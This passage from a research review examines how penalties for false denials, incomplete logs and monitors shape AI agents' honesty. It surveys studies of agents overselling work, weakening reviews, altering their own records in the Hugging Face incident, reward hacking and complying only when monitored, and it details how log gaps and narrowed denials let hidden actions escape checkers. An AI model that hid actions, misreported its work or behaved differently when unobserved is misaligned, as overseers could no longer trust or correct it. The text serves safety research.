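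### Reports that developers and judges caught

Developers sometimes notice a false report and object, which leaves a record. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. The language model GPT-5.4 extracted nearly 30,000 candidates, then removed 46% of them after reviewing its own evidence. Human annotators checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of those 200 genuine.

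Inaccurate self-reporting, in which an agent misstated the status of its own work, appeared in 22.6% of the episodes. The model's labels for the type of failure matched human experts' labels in 84% of a sample of 100. Over the study period, from September 2024 to April 2026, episodes of all kinds became less frequent, but the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew. False reports can become less common even as their share of episodes grows. For example, if episodes became half as common while the share rose from 20% to 25%, false reports per session would fall by more than a third.

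Tang and colleagues deliberately count only what a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation. They leave out cases where someone silently fixed the code. They also cannot count false denials that the developer believed, which matter most for a penalty with a blind spot.

Claude Opus 5 used written rubrics to judge about 8,600 whole sessions from SWE-chat and one organisation's internal use, so the results do not depend on complaints. It found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. Overselling means leading a user to think that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence shows. Evasion means weakening a review or a test without the user's permission, even if the agent openly says that it did so. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live system.

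The rubrics went through several revisions. People read a sample of the severe cases and compared the verdicts with a small set of hand-labelled sessions, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict. These steps mainly guard against false alarms. The published results give no error rate for the finished judge, so nobody can correct the 2% figures for cases it missed. Lies of omission were especially hard to label because the judge had to establish that something was absent from an entire session. One user's sessions supplied almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit rules for reviewing code; evasion can't occur in a session without a review rule.

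The three published rates differ by a factor of almost twenty, mainly because they answer different questions.

| What the rate counts | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Claims for which a model found no supporting action | 35.3% | Claims in final reports |
| Inaccurate self-reports | 22.6% | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | Sessions |

None of these three figures is the rate at which agents falsely deny their actions. They are also not independent, since all of them draw at least partly on SWE-chat, where most sessions used Claude Code. Agreement between them might reflect the behavior of one tool and of the developers who chose to share their work.

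### One intrusion seen through different logs

All of these studies use whatever the session log happened to contain. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of records matters by varying it, though they studied computer intrusions rather than misconduct by AI agents. They reconstructed 56 attacks from published security reports, generated the logs each attack would have left among normal activity, and used ten of the attacks for their main comparisons.

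The researchers specified which combinations of records would be enough to establish each step of an attack. For example, a record of a new file might identify the program that created it only by a process number, so an investigator would also need the record that links that number to a program. With all logs available, 70% of the steps that could be established needed at least two records. The researchers then withheld parts of the logs and counted the steps that the remaining records could establish.

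| Records available | Steps that the records can establish |
|---|---|
| All records | 97.3% |
| A sample, with related records kept or dropped together | 94.7% |
| Endpoint records only | 85.3% |
| Records within limited retention periods | 65.3% |
| Network records only | 37.3% |

Endpoint records come from the machines themselves and cover events such as a program starting or a file appearing. Network records describe the traffic between machines. A checker with only network records could not directly observe a coding agent writing a file to the local disk, however many records it had.

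The number of records is a poor guide to what they can establish. When Wang and colleagues removed the records needed to establish a chosen step, the share fell from 97.3% to 85.3%. When they removed the same number of background records, it stayed at 97.3%, by design. A developer who only counted log entries could not tell the two cases apart.

Even when the log contains enough evidence, an investigator may not find it. Wang and colleagues had eleven language models investigate the attacks by querying the records. On average across all conditions, the models retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the steps that the records could establish, and cited it in their reports for only 25.0%. With all records available, GPT-6 Astra retrieved evidence for 80.3% and MiniMax-M3 for 59.0%. In terms of the payoff calculation, the log can capture an action that the checker never inspects or fails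 to recognise.

A monitor's blind spot can also move while its average performance stays steady. The researchers compared reports based on all records with reports based on endpoint records alone, counting only steps that could be established from either set. With endpoint records alone, the share of steps with adequate citations fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the steps that had adequate citations in the first reports lost them, while other steps gained them. A developer who tracked only the monitor's average success rate would not notice this change. These percentages come from ten simulated attacks and don't measure how much of an AI agent's activity an ordinary log captures.

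### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated without permission, and that they were interested in altering the records of their own actions because they believed a scorer would read them.

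As far as METR could determine, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents were responding to a checker they expected, so an expected check can influence what agents record even when their actual reward does not depend on those records. The payoff calculation does not capture this effect because it does not include agents' beliefs about the checker.

The incident is weak evidence about false denials, however. The evaluation scored agents on whether they completed a hacking task, not on whether they reported their conduct truthfully. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts but had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so METR could not trace the behaviour to a particular reward. According to The Decoder, one of METR's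 questions for future investigations is whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

### Why these records do not identify a cause

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaia2*, a benchmark for AI assistants, that an agent learned during reinforcement learning to exploit the first version of their verifier. The link to the reward is clear in this case because they knew the reward, watched the behaviour develop under it, and saw the behaviour stop when they changed the reward by adding a check.

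AI developers do not publish the full rewards used to train the agents in these deployed sessions, so an outsider can't tell whether a given agent ever lost reward for a false denial, or which records the checker could read. Comparing models does not resolve this either. Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses in the part of Tang and colleagues' data that identified the model, which left too little variation for a comparison. In the 8,600 judged sessions, developers had used different models for different work, so a difference in rates between models might come from the tasks.

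An agent could also produce a false report without ever having been penalised for a denial. Agents in the judged sessions often described skipping a check as pragmatic, especially for a small change. A report may describe a plan that the agent abandoned, or an early action may have dropped out of the text the agent is working from. A model may also have learned from its training examples that reports of finished work usually announce success.

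Labels are also a problem, because they come from the same incomplete records as the reports they are meant to test. METR (2025) released 10,919 labelled agent transcripts because, it said, researchers lacked public datasets of realistic incidents with known answers, which limited how well they could measure a monitor's accuracy. Researchers can use such a dataset to measure how often a monitor misses misconduct that is visible in a transcript, but they would need a separate record to find misconduct that left no trace there.

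The count of contradicted denials excludes successful concealment. In the payoff example, a heavier penalty cut the rate of contradicted denials while the agent still took the shortcut every time. Comparing sessions from before and after a round of training would therefore not show whether agents had become more honest. A low observed rate is not evidence of concealment either, because an honest agent would also produce one.

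A penalty with a blind spot should not encourage the kind of false reports that researchers found. When an agent reports a push but its log shows none, simply comparing the two would cast doubt on the report. If training had taught these agents to fit their reports to what a checker can detect, such claims should have been among the first to disappear. Perhaps the developers never penalised them, used a checker that did not compare reports with tool calls, or set the penalty too low to matter.

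## Changes to rewards and records that reduce the pressure

There is no public record of a deployed agent learning to hide its actions to avoid a penalty for false denials. A developer who designs such a penalty therefore has to decide how much effort to put into closing gaps in the checks that an agent may never exploit.

### The case for treating every gap as exploitable

The route inequality implies that a gap in the checks can make hiding worthwhile for an agent if it lowers the chance of detection enough. A cautious developer would start by listing the ways an agent could produce each forbidden effect, then estimate how often the checker catches a false denial on each route. Planting known violations is one way to estimate this rate. Suppose a developer makes 60 unlogged writes outside the repository, attaches a false denial to each, and the checker catches three. The estimated rate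 is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%. In the earlier payoff example, the penalty needed for deterrence was 0.3 divided by this rate, so it could be between about 2 and 29. With 600 planted violations and 30 catches, the range narrows to between about 4 and 9.

The last step is the direct test outlined earlier, which uses a record hidden from the checker to compare copies trained with and without the penalty.

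There is also a mathematical reason not to wait for training to reveal the gaps. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks, and ask what a monitor could learn from a record of every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter value in training.

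Such a monitor can't detect whether hacks exist. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the record would look the same whether the accepted answers were all correct or some were wrong. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on this record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers. A developer therefore needs information from outside the checker.

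### Unlisted gaps, costs and gaps that do no harm

Nobody can list every gap, because a coding agent has far more options than the two routes Liu and Xia gave their networks. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an agent that can replan and retry may find a route its evaluators did not expect.

A developer can partly get around this by listing effects instead of routes. For example, a file-system monitor can record a file write whichever program made it. The developer can also block an effect instead of recording it. Lu's example is a network rule that cuts off the public internet, which works without any understanding of the agent's plan. In the coding case, a sandbox that stops programs from writing outside the repository would remove the gap for file writes. But it would also stop ordinary installers and do nothing about effects the developer had not thought of.

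Fuller records also cost money. Lu notes that more detailed monitoring requires more computation, storage and review, and suggests reserving it for selected high-risk runs. A complete file-system monitor on a developer's own machine would also record the developer's private work, whereas in training an agent can use a disposable copy of a computer that holds nobody's personal files. Expense and privacy therefore give companies a reason to monitor agents fully in training and only partially in use.

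The objection with the most evidence behind it is that many gaps do no harm. An agent has to find a gap and gain from using it, and in the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues only two of eight models learned to tamper with the test file through reinforcement learning alone. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when hacks take up a growing share of accepted answers. Let $G$, $H$ and $N$ be the correct answers, the hacks and the rejected answers. For each group, let $\bar{s}$ be the direction in which changing the model's parameters most increases the logarithm of that group's probability. If $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, this share grows when

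$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)^\top(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also pushes the model from correct answers towards hacks. It can be negative, for instance when the skills needed for correct work make cheating less likely. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with $q$, so hacking can reinforce itself once it is common.

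In a simple simulated task, when hacks started as 10% of accepted answers, correct answers became more common throughout training. When hacks started at 30%, correct answers increased and then declined, and at 50% they declined from the start. Honest performance may therefore improve for a whole training run despite a rare exploit, although these figures depend on the task.

These objections are good reasons to rank gaps, but not to ignore them. A gap deserves attention first when the agent gains a lot by hiding its actions, is unlikely to be detected, and already uses the gap sometimes. A periodic test may be enough for a gap that the agent never uses.

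### Rewarding only what the record can establish

A developer could stop rewarding claims, including denials, that can't be confirmed or refuted from the record. But if the record stays incomplete, an agent that admits a violation can then earn more reward than one that truthfully denies committing any.

The payoff example shows the problem if the penalty stays at 2 and any claim that the evidence supports earns an extra 0.2. The third column of the table shows the payoffs with this bonus and the original log. The fourth adds a complete record of file changes, and the last also requires the agent to answer the user's full question. With the complete record, the checker is assumed to catch every plain false denial.

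| What the agent does | Original reward | Bonus for supported claims | Bonus and complete record | Full question as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains and truthfully denies | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Takes the shortcut and admits it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Takes the unrecorded route and denies it | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Takes the recorded route and narrows the denial | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −1.0 |

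With the original log, the bonus makes an admitted shortcut worth more than restraint. The narrowed denial gains almost as much, because the log supports it. Restraint is worth the most only in the last column.

Bottman and Oblomkov point out that a checker limited to testing whether a proof is valid can't distinguish a bluff from an honest claim with a failed proof, so it has to give both the same reward. Withholding rewards for unproved claims therefore also penalizes honest agents that can't prove what they say.

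#### Proving that a program has no bugs

The remedy works best when the developer can make the absence claim provable. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the claim that a program is correct. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets a formal specification on every input. The model has to write both the program and the notes the verifier needs to complete the proof. The environment computes the reward from the verifier's output, which the model can't fabricate.

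A model could still cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues therefore run a separate audit whose result overrides the verifier's. For each attempt, they calculate $\Omega$, the weighted share of required proof steps that the verifier could establish, and then apply bonuses and penalties to produce this order:

| Result of an attempt | Score |
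|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Apparent proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes its conclusion | −2 or less |

So an honest failure earns more than either kind of cheating, and trying earns more than giving up. On held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of programs with formal specifications, the share of programs that the verifier certified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a reward that only recorded success or failure, the share reached 71.0% under otherwise identical conditions. That comparison measures the value of partial credit, not how much cheating the audit prevented.

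The method needs a specification that captures what the user wants. In a second set of tasks, based on real software issues, the model proved properties of a simplified version of each change. After training, every held-out program passed the verifier, but a proof about the simplified version does not guarantee that the real repair works. When the model also had to write the actual repair, 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's withheld tests, up from 59.6% before training.

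The training environment can check the claim "I changed no files outside the repository" simply by comparing the file system before and after the session. This catches any lasting change, however the agent made it, but misses a file that the agent wrote and then deleted. Catching that would require a record of every write.

### Letting the checker set the question

In the payoff table, the narrowed denial still earned the most after the developer had completed the record, because the agent chose what its statement covered. Ma and colleagues closed a similar loophole by counting the required proof steps before each attempt began. If $N_c$ is the number of required steps of kind $c$ and $e_c$ the number of failures that the verifier reports, the agent's score for that kind is

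$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\,N_c - e_c)}{N_c}.$$

The agent can't raise this score by proving something trivial, because an extra easy step doesn't count towards $N_c$. The same rule would have stopped the order-handling agent from improving its score by removing orders from its scope.

The checker could ask the coding agent whether it, or any program it started, created, changed or deleted a file outside the repository. The agent would have to answer yes or no and list any such files, so "I made no edits with the editing tool" would not count as an answer.

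Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, questioned models that had secret instructions and found that the form of a question also influences whether a model admits something. Asking a model to choose between two full statements, one of which admitted a secret objective, often worked better than an open question or a short yes-or-no question. Starting with such a choice also made the models reveal more when open questions followed, while starting with open questions led to more denials and refusals. Questions about whether the model's behaviour was harmful worked worst, partly because some secret objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. A checker should therefore ask what the agent did and leave someone else to judge whether it was harmful.

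A fixed question can't cover what the developer didn't think to ask. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions have this problem, and they give an example in which the model left out its reason for acting. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), the model was warned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit.

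### Rewarding admissions separately

OpenAI's confession training rewards admissions separately from the task, so a model loses little by admitting what it did. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this method 25% of the time, and in those cases training targeted the model's report instead of the task.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, gives results for the fine-tuned version of GPT-5 Thinking. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. Across five evaluations of hallucination, in which a model states something it has made up, the outcomes were:

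| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary does not explain the remaining 4.7%. On these numbers, the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations but also confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the answers that had no hallucinations. False confessions make an honest agent's reports less useful, and a developer who punished admitted violations would sometimes punish an agent that had done nothing wrong.

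#### A weak judge and a missing record

Barak and colleagues tested a model with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%. This fits Barak and colleagues' argument that admissions are easy to verify.

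This is good evidence that honest confession can persist even when the judge makes mistakes. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the record has a gap, because this judge could see every sentence and could in principle have counted the words. If a program writes an unlogged file, a judge that reads only the conversation has no record of the file to check.

Barak and colleagues also found that confessions were more likely to be wrong when the model was confused about what it had done than when it had misbehaved intentionally. Reducing the penalty for admissions would therefore do little to prevent false denials that the model believes.

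#### Practising admission on questions with known answers

Li and colleagues avoided having to judge an agent's conduct by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In each conversation, the model gave an answer and then said truthfully whether it had been correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Because the researchers knew every correct answer, the training had no blind spot that the model could learn to use.

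Li and colleagues then gave the model tasks with a hidden objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and instructed it to keep the objective secret. Each task lasted 20 to 150 turns, after which they asked the model directly whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. Depending on the task, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, while the original model revealed none. When the fine-tuned model was also given an innocent cover story, it revealed about as much in three of the four tasks.

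The training did not change how often the model completed its hidden objective. The instructions that the models revealed were also still in their context, and the models admitted to them whether or not they had carried them out. That is easier than recalling an action from much earlier, and the result may not apply to a habit of hiding learned through reinforcement learning.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues repeated the training with hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the improvement in honesty disappeared when they trained the model to admit errors according to the true answers, which contradicted what it apparently believed. Much of the improvement returned when they followed the model's beliefs instead. Nobody has tested this with logs, but a checker that often mislabels denials because its log is incomplete might similarly train an agent to give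 the answers the checker rewards, without making it more honest in other situations.

#### The cost in factual errors

Training a model to make mistakes can make it less accurate. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks once they prompted the model to reason step by step. But in a follow-up project in spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the original recipe on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, and the fine-tuned model got 43% of them wrong. Their own version, which also used wrong answers the model would never have given by itself, produced an error rate of 48%.

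Chaurasia and colleagues then replaced these with the model's own mistakes. The error rate fell to 11%, close to the 9% they measured for the untrained model, but most of the benefit was lost. When a prompt told the model to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, the first version confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to right ones. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the gap was only 5 points, no better than the original model's. All of this work used GPT-4.1, so other models may behave differently, and most versions were trained only once.

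Li and colleagues also tried leaving the working agent unchanged and questioning a fine-tuned copy that read the agent's transcript. This avoids the loss of accuracy and still worked much better than questioning the original model, but the copy revealed fewer details and was less reliable when it had a cover story. Because the copy saw only the transcript, it could not have reported an action that left no trace there.

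### Auditing a sample with a better instrument

A complete record may be too expensive for every training session but affordable for some. If the checker normally catches a share $p$ of false denials on a route, and the developer audits a random share $\rho$ of sessions with an instrument that misses nothing, the share caught becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\rho.$$

In the payoff example, with the question fixed and the penalty still at 2, the unrecorded route earns $0.9 - 2p'$. This falls below the 0.6 for refraining once $p'$ exceeds 15%. The ordinary checker catches 5%, so the developer has to audit about 11% of sessions to reach that threshold.

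GRPO needs more audits than this, because it rescales the scores in each group. In groups with four honest attempts and four hidden ones, the updates stop favouring hiding on average only once the developer audits about 26% of sessions. An enormous penalty would lower that share to about 21%. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't tell which sessions the developer will audit.

The audits have to use an instrument that covers the gap in the log, such as the file-system monitor, not just more of the log's entries.

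#### What audits correct

Moya and colleagues use audits more directly. Each audit reveals whether an accepted answer was really correct, and they use the hacks they find to adjust the training update. Let $g$ be the direction that increases the verifier's reward and $p_A$ the probability that the model produces an audited hack. They add the correction

$$u = -\gamma\, P_\perp \nabla p_A,$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength and $P_\perp$ removes any part of the correction that points along $g$. The correction pushes the model away from the audited hacks without changing how fast acceptance rises at that moment. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so whatever the correction takes away from hacks it adds to correct answers.

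They tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which these two were right and the others wrong, so the model could get the reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct. When the researchers audited only a random quarter of accepted answers, the model still answered correctly 95.2% of the time.

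The small difference between full and partial auditing probably depends on the task. The hint offered one obvious way to cheat, so pushing the model away from the hacks in the audited quarter also pushed it away from the rest. An agent with several unrelated ways of hiding an action might stop using those the audits found and keep using the others. The theorem behind the method requires audits to cover every hack the model produces, although partial coverage can be enough if the audited hacks are representative.

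The audits in this experiment were also always right. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate labels weaken the correction, and an audit with its own blind spot would leave the developer with the original problem and the added expense of auditing.

### Keeping some observations out of the reward

If a developer uses every record to set the reward, none is left for checking whether training worked. Lu proposes "silent monitoring", in which a monitor collects an agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. The monitor does not question the agent or change its rewards, and reports only to human evaluators. Because no penalty depends on the monitor's findings, reinforcement learning does not directly favour behaviour that the monitor misses.

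In training, this means using some audited sessions to set rewards and others only to measure whether false denials have declined or moved. If a developer then trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best record in the measurement sessions, that record also exerts selection pressure, though much less than a reward in every session would.

A model's written reasoning can serve the same purpose. Barak and colleagues want to put any pressure to look honest on the confession and none on the reasoning. In their tests, a monitor with the confession often did worse than one with the reasoning, though sometimes the confession improved the result. Many of these tests were poorly suited to confessions because they concerned what had influenced an answer, not whether the model had done something wrong.

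Lu notes that silent monitoring can't correct the agent, because the findings never reach it. He also warns that an agent may recognise that it is being monitored and change its behaviour anyway. His article sets out a design and does not report an experiment.

### Complete monitoring during training

If training takes place in a disposable environment, a developer might be able to monitor all of it. In Liu and Xia's game, complete coverage removed most of the move to the shadow route. A developer might naturally hope that an agent trained this way would also behave well later, when its users monitor only part of its work.

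In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested this hope with Kimi K2.6, an open model. They first trained it on synthetic documents and example tasks to give it traits that they think ordinary training could produce. The model aimed to help as many people as possible over time, treated rules as means to an end, and knew how monitoring worked. None of this material included instructions to behave differently when unmonitored.

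They then used reinforcement learning to teach it company rules that made it less helpful. In one environment, the model had to sell users an expensive plan when the free one suited them. In another, it had to skip error checks for users who did not pay, and in a third it had to pass sensitive questions to a weaker model. A file in the environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session, and a policy document warned that breaking the rules could lead to the model's removal from service. Every training session was monitored, so a model that always complied would have earned the same reward as one that complied only under monitoring.

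The researchers measured how much more often the model complied with monitoring than without it. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Environment | Difference before reinforcement learning | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the expensive plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| Skipping error checks | 1 point | 61 points |
| Passing on sensitive questions | 18 points | 43 points |

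Before this training, the model followed the rules only 1% to 19% of the time, even when monitored. Training taught it to comply in monitored sessions, but much of that compliance did not carry over to unmonitored ones. A large difference between monitored and unmonitored compliance could mean that the model had not generalised yet, but its written reasoning suggests the difference was more deliberate. After training, the model reasoned about the consequences of being observed in 92% to 100% of the monitored cases where it complied, compared with 2% to 26% before. The researchers have not yet checked the classifier that produced these figures against human labels.

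The results depended heavily on the traits. A control model without them, given the same reinforcement learning, showed no such difference in two of the three environments. In the third it showed some difference, which the researchers attribute to following the policy rather than reasoning about oversight. The control had also received much less fine-tuning, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the traits' content from that of the amount of training. The result replicated fully in one other model, Qwen3.8-27B, and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models.

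Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose traits they expected to lead to this behaviour and versions of the tasks in which the model already showed some of the reasoning they were looking for. The training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the difference had begun to shrink as the model started to comply without monitoring too. The experiment shows that complete monitoring in training can leave this problem in place, but not how often it would. The researchers measured compliance with rules and never asked the model to report what it had done.

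The payoff calculation would not have predicted this result, since the reward gave the model no reason either to change its behavior without a monitor or to keep it the same. A developer could reward consistent behavior by adding training sessions that appear unmonitored but in which a hidden record still determines the reward. An agent that complied only under visible monitoring would lose reward in those sessions. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only as long as the agent could not tell these sessions from truly unmonitored ones.
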